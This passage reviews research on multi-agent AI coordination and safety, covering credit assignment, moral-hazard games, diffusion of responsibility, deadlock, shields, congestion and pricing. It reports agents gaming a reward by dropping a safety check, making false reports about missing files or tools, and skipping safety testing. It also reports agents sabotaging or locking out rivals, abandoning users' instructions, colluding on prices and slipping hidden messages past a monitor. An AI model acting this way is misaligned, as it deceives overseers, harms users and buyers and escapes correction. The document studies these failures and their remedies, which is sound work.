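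Without training, dividing the work made results worse, and discussion hardly helped. After training, the pair beat a single larger model on problems that suited two authors. The one-turn result is the fairer comparison because the multi-turn version also received error reports from external tools.

MAGRPO raised scores much more on a writing task, from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum for pairs of summaries. The reward measured the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words. The agents learned to satisfy these criteria together, but the scores do not show that readers would prefer their summaries.

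A shared reward can also produce lazy agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which one agent plans a solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. To measure an agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and checked how much the next output changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. Afterwards, the second agent often left its answer blank or copied the plan. Accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is the stronger evidence.

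The agent was lazy even though this saved it no effort. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which averages over the number of turns. If one solution takes two turns and another takes six for the same reward, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight. Blank and copied answers lead to shorter exchanges, so training favours them. Removing the averaging helped but did not solve the problem, and the researchers also added a reward for steps that influence later ones.

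Rewarding visible teamwork has its own risks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes "pseudo-parallelism", in which a lead agent earns a bonus for parallel work and so starts helpers that do nothing useful.

Text offers a more direct way to assign credit. If a record contains everything that later agents will read, a program can go back to any message, replace it and rerun the rest of the job, which is hard to do in a physical environment. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), does this with several alternative messages. It runs each one to the end, sometimes repeatedly, and compares its average reward with the mean of the others. If three alternatives average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the mean of the last two is 0.375, so the first has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375.

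Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy of these estimates against a reference based on 16 reruns per message. With four reruns, C3's ranking of the alternatives correlated at 0.69 with the reference. Two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so C3 came close to the practical limit. The ranking from a critic trained on the same data correlated at only 0.29. Their two-agent team scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 when trained with C3 than with MAGRPO.

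The reruns are valid only if the record is complete. If an agent has sent an email or changed an outside database, restoring the text does not undo those actions. Long jobs also leave fewer reruns for each decision. A budget of eight spread over five decision points allows fewer than two per point, which is too few to compare alternatives.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) stays closer to the difference reward by comparing the result with and without an agent. This often improved two-agent reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets. Chen and colleagues point out that removing an agent leaves a gap where later agents would normally see a message, which may change their behavior. Crediting an agent for its presence is therefore a poor way to judge whether it wrote the right message.

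### Allocating tasks and keeping partners informed

MAS researchers approach coordination through explicit procedures that agents can follow without learning them. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith introduced in 1980, agents allocate work much as companies put contracts out to tender:

1. A manager announces a task, its requirements and a deadline for bids.
2. Agents that can do the task send bids, for example the time they would need.
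3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also divide the task and act as manager for the parts.

Suppose A needs 10 minutes to review module X and 11 to review module Y, while B needs 30 and 12, and each can take only one module. If the manager announces both tasks together, it can give X to A and Y to B for a total of 22 minutes. If it awards Y before announcing X, A wins Y with a bid of 11, B has to take X, and the total rises to 41. The protocol prevents two agents from unknowingly doing the same job, but the allocation depends on how the manager runs the auction. A good allocation also requires accurate bids and a manager that has thought of every task.

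Joint intentions apply after the work has been allocated. In the theory that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990, agents with a joint intention are committed to a goal together. An agent that comes to believe the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must make sure its partners know before it drops the goal. If B finds that the code for Y is missing, it has to tell A, which might otherwise wait for a review that will never arrive.

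Language-model agents do not reliably do either of these things unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each had its own documents and tools. About three quarters of the 488 scenarios were cooperative. In one, for example, lawyers' agents had to assemble a document from files that several of them held.

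Agents often contacted nobody, even with a full directory of their peers. Whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task named the documents that others held. Some lead agents reported a file as "not provided" when a peer they had never contacted had it. Others submitted the work before their peers had replied, which happened more often in larger teams. A contract net would force the lead agent to announce what it needs, and a duty to report would give it a reason to wait.

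However, a report can be wrong. One agent claimed that it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source on its own initiative to check a peer's factual claim. Requiring agents to announce that a goal is impossible would spread such an error faster, so the team also needs someone to check the announcement.

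### One word that helps and lessons that hurt

Sometimes agents only need to know what the others intend. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play a four-player Stag Hunt, with and without the chance to send a one-word message first. Messaging raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In a group made up of two pairs of same-family models, it raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%.

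As in the two-player Stag Hunt, a message helps by making each player more confident that the others will hunt. This confidence matters more in a larger group. If a hunt needs all four players and each of the other three joins independently with probability 0.8, all three join only 51% of the time. The message is not binding, but a player that expects the others to hunt prefers to hunt too, so it has little reason to do otherwise after saying it will hunt.

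The same models also played ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could punish one another.

| Value of the pool | Messages | Contributions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the contributions | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 times the contributions | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 times the contributions | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 times the contributions | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes, so it does better by letting others contribute. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, a player gets back every token it contributes. This removes the conflict of interest, so players need messages only to coordinate.

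The researchers also tried to teach cooperation through a curriculum. Agents played short prisoner's dilemmas and a short public goods game before the ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the agents then saw in their prompts. The curriculum lowered the agents' average payoff in the final game by 27.4%, from 211.7 tokens without it to 153.6 with it.

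The lessons lowered the agents' earnings. Agents that played the same sequence of games but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1 tokens. In 62% of the explanations from the full curriculum, agents expected betrayal because of what had happened earlier, compared with fewer than 5% under the bland advice. Defection had been the sensible choice in the short games, and the agents applied that lesson to a longer game where cooperation could work. A curriculum that began with coordination games might have taught more useful lessons, but Madmoun and Lahlou did not test one.

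### Who pays for the safety check?

Agents may want the same result and still avoid the work it requires. Moral hazard arises when an agent must make an effort that the others cannot see, and the others get most of the benefit. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in teams in 1982. Suppose a check is worth 1 point to a team, and the effort of doing it takes 0.45 points from the agent responsible. If that agent receives 40% of the benefit, it gains 0.40 points and loses 0.45, so it will skip the check, although doing it would make the team as a whole 0.55 points better off.

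Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a text-based experiment called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In its main version, two agents each have a case with several options. Both can see how much each option is worth, but one option in each case is secretly unsafe. Play goes through these stages:

1. Each agent either answers a local question for 0.35 points or pays a query cost k to learn which option is unsafe in its partner's case.
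2. An agent that queried can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. The correct choice, the most valuable safe option, earns it 0.15 points.
4. If both choose correctly, the team earns 1 more point, which the agents normally split equally.

To test the effect of incentives alone, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's share s of the team's point. The script ensured that the agent always made the correct choice in its own case and that the team succeeded only if the agent queried. Its payoffs were therefore:

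- **Querying:** 0.15 + s − k
- **Answering the local question:** 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50

The two payoffs are equal when s = 0.35 + k. A selfish agent should query if its share is above this value and answer the local question if its share is below it. With a query penalty of k = 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. At a share of 0.40, querying yields 0.45 points, less than the 0.50 for the local answer. At a share of 0.50, querying yields 0.55. The team gains from the query in both cases.

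The table compares this test, run at nine query costs, with the full game between two agents at a cost of 0.10.

| Model | Average distance from the predicted boundary | Query rate in the full game | Team success in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 44% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | none, always queried more than half the time | 51% | 22% |
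| Claude Fable 5 | none, always queried more than half the time | 27% | 0% |

All five models correctly identified the action with the higher payoff in at least 99.7% of comprehension questions. Yet Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the scripted decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Some of their explanations acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the partner. Fable 5 rarely queried in the full game, however, so its choices with a scripted partner poorly predicted its behavior in a team.

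The full game has different incentives because an agent does not know whether its partner will query. With equal shares, its payoffs are:

| | Partner queries | Partner answers locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent queries** | 0.65 − k | −k |
| **Agent answers locally** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When a query costs 0.10, the game is a Stag Hunt, and an agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. At a cost of 0.15, a selfish agent would stop querying even if its partner was certain to query. At 0.20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent earns 0.45 if both query but could earn 0.50 by leaving the querying to its partner. Above 0.30, both are better off answering locally. GPT-5.6 Sol kept cooperating well beyond the 0.15 threshold, querying 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30 and 4% of the time at 0.40.

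### How optimising for success removed the check

Malenfant then tried to improve the agents with GEPA, in which a model reads records of its past games and their scores and rewrites its own instructions. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, meaning the agents had almost stopped checking.

The agents had found that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so they could avoid it by choosing the second-highest. Nobody had told them this, but they could work it out from the scores of many games. Optimising the score favoured this shortcut, because an agent that used it and also answered its local question could earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, while one that queried could earn at most 0.55.

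Malenfant exposed the shortcut by changing the pattern without letting the agents adapt. Muse Spark's team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when it was always the least valuable option. With its original instructions, Muse Spark succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games, respectively. Three optimisation runs with Opus 4.8 all reached 100% success in the original game. Only one produced agents that queried, and only those agents still succeeded after the change.

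CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative, changes the evidence used to choose new instructions. For each visible situation, it creates four versions with different unsafe options. The versions look identical to an agent that does not query, so no fixed rule based on visible values can solve them all. CREDIT replays each version with and without the query and compares the team scores. It credits a query only if the agent makes it in all four versions and it beats the best local answer in every one.

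If both agents query and succeed, their average score is 0.55. If one answers locally instead and its partner then chooses wrongly, the average falls to 0.20, so the query was worth 0.35. If the partner guesses correctly, the average rises to 0.775, so the query was worth −0.225. One lucky guess among the four versions reduces the credit to zero. CREDIT also trains querying, reporting and the use of warnings separately before combining them, because a useful query earns nothing if the partner ignores the warning.

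With CREDIT, Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 queried every time and succeeded in every test game under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time in the original game but succeeded in only 42% of games, because its agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

CREDIT can also preserve a check that is no longer needed. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, Opus 4.8 kept querying every time, although the replays without a query did at least as well. The method requires a designer who knows which check matters and can build the alternative versions. That is easy in this game but may be hard when a team reviews real software.

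### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

Agents can neglect a check even when doing it has no personal downside. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine ran on the same model and had the same goal. An earlier taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025) had grouped the failures of language-model teams into poor system design, misalignment between agents and gaps in checking the result. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for a cause that could explain why teams made less safe choices than a single agent.

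In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% goal required treating at least 27, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

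The second task was to build a news recommender that attracted many views while limiting misinformation. This task was also impossible to do fully. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. The table shows how many percentage points lower the safety score was for teams than for single agents.

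| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave on another task.

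Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Agents often worked only on their assigned module, which can be a reasonable way to follow instructions, but no module covered the safety of the whole program.

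Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether any agent noticed the harm, and to 3.9 after also adjusting for whether any tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

This does not prove cause and effect, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

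The remedies had very different results:

| Change to the team | Result in the two software tasks |
|---|---|
| One coder leads on safety and may change any module, and the manager writes a safety specification | Most reliable, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the recommender task |
| Safety lead alone | Often effective, but uneven across models |
| Safety specification alone | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
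| Group chat | Some improvement for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on sepsis, otherwise unreliable |
| Review by other agents, with or without a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| Every coder is responsible for safety | Unreliable |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Unreliable |

Giving one agent both the task and the authority to change other agents' code often worked, while making everyone responsible did not. In contract-net terms, the manager had not announced one of the jobs, and appointing a lead assigned it. The written specification seems to work differently, since it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. The researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

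A similar remedy worked outside software. Teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful requests such as evading sanctions, and another model scored the proposals for ethics. Teams scored lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Teams with both an ethics lead and a safety document scored highest. All of these teams used Claude models, and a lead that runs on the same model as the other agents may miss the same problems they do.

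## What failures arise when many agents interact, and which can be prevented by design?

A team that shares a goal can still fail, for instance through diffusion of responsibility. Agents that work for different people can fail in further ways. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is desirable:

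- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together.
- **Conflict:** agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that some of them could improve on without making any other agent worse off.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete or act independently.

Conflict in this sense includes mutual defection and even traffic jams. Designers need to distinguish the categories because a remedy for one failure can cause another. For example, a message channel that helps a team divide its work also lets rival sellers agree on prices.

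Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned one on the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone on the road follows it, but together the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

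### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also miscoordinate because they are too similar. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) with the same name. In another experiment, agents could choose any impressive project, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. They could message each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

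A duplicate name is easy to fix, but the same tendency can defeat a safety check. Suppose two reviewers each miss a given fault 10% of the time. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both miss it with probability

0.01 + 0.09ρ

When two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is one half, and 10% if they always miss the same faults. Each reviewer's own error rate is the same in all three cases, so testing agents one at a time cannot reveal a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model or a context. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this "monoculture collapse" as a risk even when one organisation controls every agent.

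Using different models can reduce the correlation if they do not share the same weakness. When the problem is only that agents choose alike, randomness can be enough. In the El Farol Bar problem, for example, 100 people each decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant with at most 60 guests. If they all apply the same rule to the same attendance figures, they all come or all stay away. If each independently comes with probability one half, the bar is overcrowded on only about 2% of nights.

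Language models do not reliably find such a solution. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that the models shared limited capacity no better than humans or simple baseline strategies. They can also leave capacity idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups could use two services, one of which had recovered from a failure. In most of the exploration conditions, they completed only about two of eight attainable jobs, almost all at the other service. They did much better in only one condition. There, agents based on a Haiku model crowded into the recovered service and completed 6.08 jobs on average. Agents based on a Luna model used both services and completed 7.50.

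### Deadlock, and how to rule it out

In the Dining Philosophers problem, a standard test in computer science, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. This is a deadlock, in which each agent waits for something that another holds.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to five language models, with all philosophers acting at the same time. The models deadlocked in 25% of runs (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and agents that chose at random did so in 13%. The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed only the rules of interaction:

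| Change | Runs ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Instruction to wait a random time before picking up a fork | 0% |
| Instruction for neighbours to start with opposite forks | 0% |
| Ten philosophers in place of five | 10% |

The rule about opposite forks provably prevents deadlock if every agent obeys it. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold a fork on the same side, which cannot happen if some must take the right fork first and others the left. Random waiting makes deadlock unlikely but still possible. The tests are also small, so a deadlock rate of 0% in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

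Taking turns prevents the simultaneous grab, but it did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs when the philosophers acted one after another, because it waited so often that the runs reached their time limit.

Suppose agent A locks file X and then file Y, while agent B locks Y and then X. If either agent locks both files before the other begins, both can finish. But if A locks X and B locks Y, each waits for the file the other holds, and neither can continue. Tests will miss this deadlock if A always locks both files before B begins. Real protocols have more agents and messages, so a designer can easily overlook a deadlock.

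Model checking finds such faults by exploring every possible order of events in a formal model of the system. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the protocol for a team of agents, and a model checker tested it. Whenever the checker found a sequence of steps that led to deadlock, the language model used that sequence to repair the protocol. In the two-file example, the repair is for both agents to lock X first. All 48 test protocols passed, 62.5% of them on the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs.

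The check guarantees that the modelled protocol cannot deadlock, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. It assumes limits on how many messages can queue. It does not guarantee that the agents will finish, that each will get its turn, or that their work will be good.

The guarantee also covers only the protocol, not the language models that carry it out. With the same software running the agents, checked protocols lowered the rate of deadlock or endless unproductive activity from 31.1% to 14.1%. That software blocked messages and locks that the protocol did not declare, but it did not enforce the order of steps. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of runs under this software still deadlocked because agents took permitted steps in the wrong order. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) instead derives each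 agent's part from a diagram of the whole exchange, so the message structure is free of deadlock from the start. This method also does not guarantee the content of the messages.

### Limits on average harm

Some hazards depend on how agents act from moment to moment, such as two robots colliding. Safe MARL addresses these during training. Each agent has one or more costs, for example the number of collisions, and the agents learn to

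maximise the expected team reward, subject to each expected cost ≤ its limit.

Suppose two robots can drive fast, earning a reward of 10 per trip with an average of 0.3 collisions, or slowly, earning 6 with no collisions. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip, the best policy is to drive fast on one third of trips, for an average reward of 7.33. The robots still collide about once in ten trips, because the limit applies to the average and not to each trip.

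*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm of this kind, MACPO. The agents update one after another, and each takes the earlier updates into account. Gu and colleagues proved that no update lowers the team's expected reward and that every expected cost stays within its limit throughout training. The proof requires exact estimates of how good each action is, very small policy changes in every situation, and a starting policy that already respects the limits.

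Large neural networks cannot meet these conditions, so the practical version estimates the quantities from samples and may produce a policy that breaks a limit. When that happens, a recovery step reduces the cost. In tests on simulated robots whose body parts belonged to different agents, MACPO reduced the costs to zero or nearly zero, even from an unsafe start. HAPPO, an algorithm without constraints, earned at least as much reward on every task but violated the limits.

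Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs, but a group may cause one violation together. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying one load towards an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. The method instead divides the penalty according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, so robots whose effects are in the ratio 6:3:1 receive 60%, 30% and 10% of it. In the transport task, the rate of safe and successful trips was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. Calculating the shares requires a simulator that shows how a small change in any action alters everything afterwards, which a conversation between language models does not provide.

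### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks actions before they take effect and replaces any that would break a formal rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from single learners to groups. In the paper's example, two agents stand next to each other in a corridor. If one stays and the other tries to move into its cell, the shield makes both stay and gives a small penalty to the agent whose move it changed.

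A shield that blocks only the last step before a collision can fail, because the agents may already be in a position where every move is unsafe. The shield therefore keeps agents within a set of states, calculated in advance, from which they can remain safe indefinitely. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that shields which look only a few steps ahead lose this guarantee. For example, a shield that looks three steps ahead could let two vehicles enter a long single-lane tunnel from opposite ends, because neither would break a rule within those three steps.

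A full shield guarantees that the agents never break the rule, even during learning. MACPO only limits average cost, which is a much weaker guarantee. The shield requires a safe starting state, a model that captures every way of breaking the rule, and the power to override all the agents. The model can be coarse, and for the corridor it needs only the distance between the agents and the effect of their moves.

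The computation needed for one shield covering all agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five possible moves each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They instead gave each area of the map its own shield and required agents to request permission to cross between areas. In two tests with four agents, agents without shields collided about 207 times in the first and 14,419 times in the second over 20,000 training episodes, while agents with shields never collided. The shielded agents earned less reward in the second test.

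Larger collision penalties did not achieve the same result. Some independent learners still collided, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

For language models, a shield checks tool calls, such as a refund or a change to a database. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks calls that violate a written manual and advises the agent how to proceed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that enforces rules about the order of actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. Agents using it obeyed the specified rules in 100% of tests. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates the probability that an agent will later reach an unsafe state, so its protection depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

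Shields have limits even for a single agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026) cites a benchmark in which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language requirements into a formal planning language. A shield built from a wrong translation enforces the wrong requirement, however reliably it works. In another study the paper reviews, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and complete in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Runtime guarantees for language models also cover only single steps or short sequences. In a group of agents, two tool calls may each be harmless alone but cause damage together, so a shield would have to check both.

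### Congestion and tolls

The failures described so far can occur even when all agents want the same thing, but congestion is a form of conflict, because each agent gains by using a shared resource and slows the others down. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns and can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

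The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so every driver chooses it and the trip takes everyone an hour. If a fraction x took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average is lowest at x = ½, where it is ¾ of an hour. This even split is not stable, because drivers on the wide road take an hour and could cut their trip to half an hour by switching.

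A toll makes the best split stable. Added traffic on the narrow road delays the drivers already there by a total of x hours per unit added, which is ½ at the best split. With a toll worth half an hour, taking the narrow road is equivalent to spending x + ½ hours, and drivers are indifferent between the roads exactly when x = ½. Each driver still bears the equivalent of one hour, in time or in time plus toll. The saving of ¼ hour per driver is in the toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if they get the money back. An equal refund to everyone, whichever road they take, lowers each driver's total to the equivalent of ¾ hour without changing the choice of road.

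Adding capacity can make congestion worse, which is called Braess's paradox. In the version used in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), each of two routes has one link that takes a fixed hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. If drivers split evenly between the routes, every trip takes 1.5 hours. A shortcut that takes no time is then added between the two x-hour links. At first, a trip through it takes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour, so drivers switch to it until everyone uses both x-hour links and every trip takes 2 hours. Closing the shortcut would save each driver half an hour. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) uses 18 language-model agents in repeated games of this kind to study how the description of past rounds affects their choices.

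Anthropic's agents caused severe congestion when they managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for access 30 times per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent can get ahead by asking more often than the others, but when they all do this, the extra requests only add to the load.

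Randomised waiting is a common remedy for a related problem, the "thundering herd". Suppose a service can handle 10 requests per second and 100 agents lose their connection at once. If they all retry after one second, 100 requests arrive together and most fail again. If each agent waits a random time of up to 10 seconds, about 10 requests arrive per second. Engineers often double the waiting period after each failure, which spreads the load further.

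A selfish agent gains by retrying a failed request immediately while the others wait. A rate limit solves this because the service refuses requests above a set number per agent. It works as long as an agent cannot get a second allowance under another name. *HiveMind* (2026) instead lets a central scheduler decide when agents retry, using rising response times as an early sign of overload. The scheduler covers all agents that share one access key, so it suits a company that runs many agents but not a public service with unrelated users.

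A toll has an advantage over an equal limit when some jobs are more urgent than others, because those who need the capacity most can pay for more of it. An automated agent responds to a toll only if its instructions or budget make it take the toll into account.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also created a conflict that a toll would not resolve. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Each model tested went through 120 of these episodes, which lasted up to four hours each.

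All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own programs and locked rivals out of the shared machine. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly shutting out the rest or never settled. In other episodes, all agents but one gave up.

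Even in episodes that ended peacefully, the two Mythos models often excluded their rivals first and reversed this later. Their greater ability helped them negotiate, but it also let them use force more quickly. Some of the truces also raise the question of whether the agents had the authority to make them. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest for the fastest version of the program, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. In one, the agent that favoured the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would help it win. In many successful truces, by contrast, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene.

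Ordinary access control would prevent much of this. If one agent has permission to change the program and the others can only propose changes, none can lock the rest out. A person still has to decide which of the three instructions the agents should follow, but the agents cannot do much damage in the meantime.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

If the two agents in the common example are sellers, cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one, and buyers pay for the sellers' gains from cooperation.

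In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. They saw the previous round's prices but could not communicate. They typically learned to earn 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competitive firms. To find out why, the researchers forced one learner to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next few rounds. This retaliation made the cut unprofitable and so kept the high price stable, in the same way that Tit-for-Tat supports cooperation.

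Later researchers disputed how far this result extends. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than would be practical for most sellers. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) showed that the outcome depends on the learning rule. Prices came close to the competitive level when the learners also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that high prices can result from too little exploration, because a learner that never properly tests a lower price may stay at a high one without any threat of punishment. Buyers pay too much in either case, but the remedies differ. More exploration would bring down prices that are high by accident, but learners that punish price cuts could return to high prices afterwards.

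Hammond and colleagues also cite evidence from a real market, a study by Assad and colleagues (2020) of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted them and did not change if only one had. This suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, though the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used them.

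Language-model agents can reach high prices without a long learning phase. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. In Anthropic's experiment, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

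Suppose two sellers pay 10 for an item and share 100 buyers equally at a price of 20, so each earns 500. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 wins every buyer and earns 999, but only until its rival responds. If the rival matches the new price at once, each seller has 50 buyers and the first earns 499.50. Public prices that sellers can change quickly therefore remove the reward for undercutting, even if the sellers have made no agreement and sent no secret messages that a monitor could find.

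Even when agents do communicate, monitoring their messages can miss collusion. In a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got a hidden message to another model past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Other proposals change the market itself. Larger minimum price increments can obstruct collusion, and a shopping platform can change how it chooses which offer to display most prominently. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have tried such measures only in a narrow range of economic settings.

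### Which remedies have researchers tried on language models?

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock over shared resources | Fixed order or random waiting | One model went from 90% to 0% |
| Hidden fault in a protocol | Model checking | Deadlock and similar failures fell from 31.1% to 14.1% |
| Unsafe action | Shield | Rules enforced for single agents, sometimes with few tasks completed |
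| High average harm in training | Safe MARL | Main tests used simulated robots |
| Correlated mistakes | Different models and contexts | Anthropic expects more variety outside its tests but did not measure the benefit |
| Congestion | Toll | Indirect, through taxes in simulated economies |
| Flood of requests | Rate limit and central retries | Built for agents sharing an access key |
| Incompatible tasks | Access control and a human decision | Some agents asked for a human unprompted |
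| High prices without an agreement | Changes to market rules or learning | Main tests used simpler pricing algorithms |

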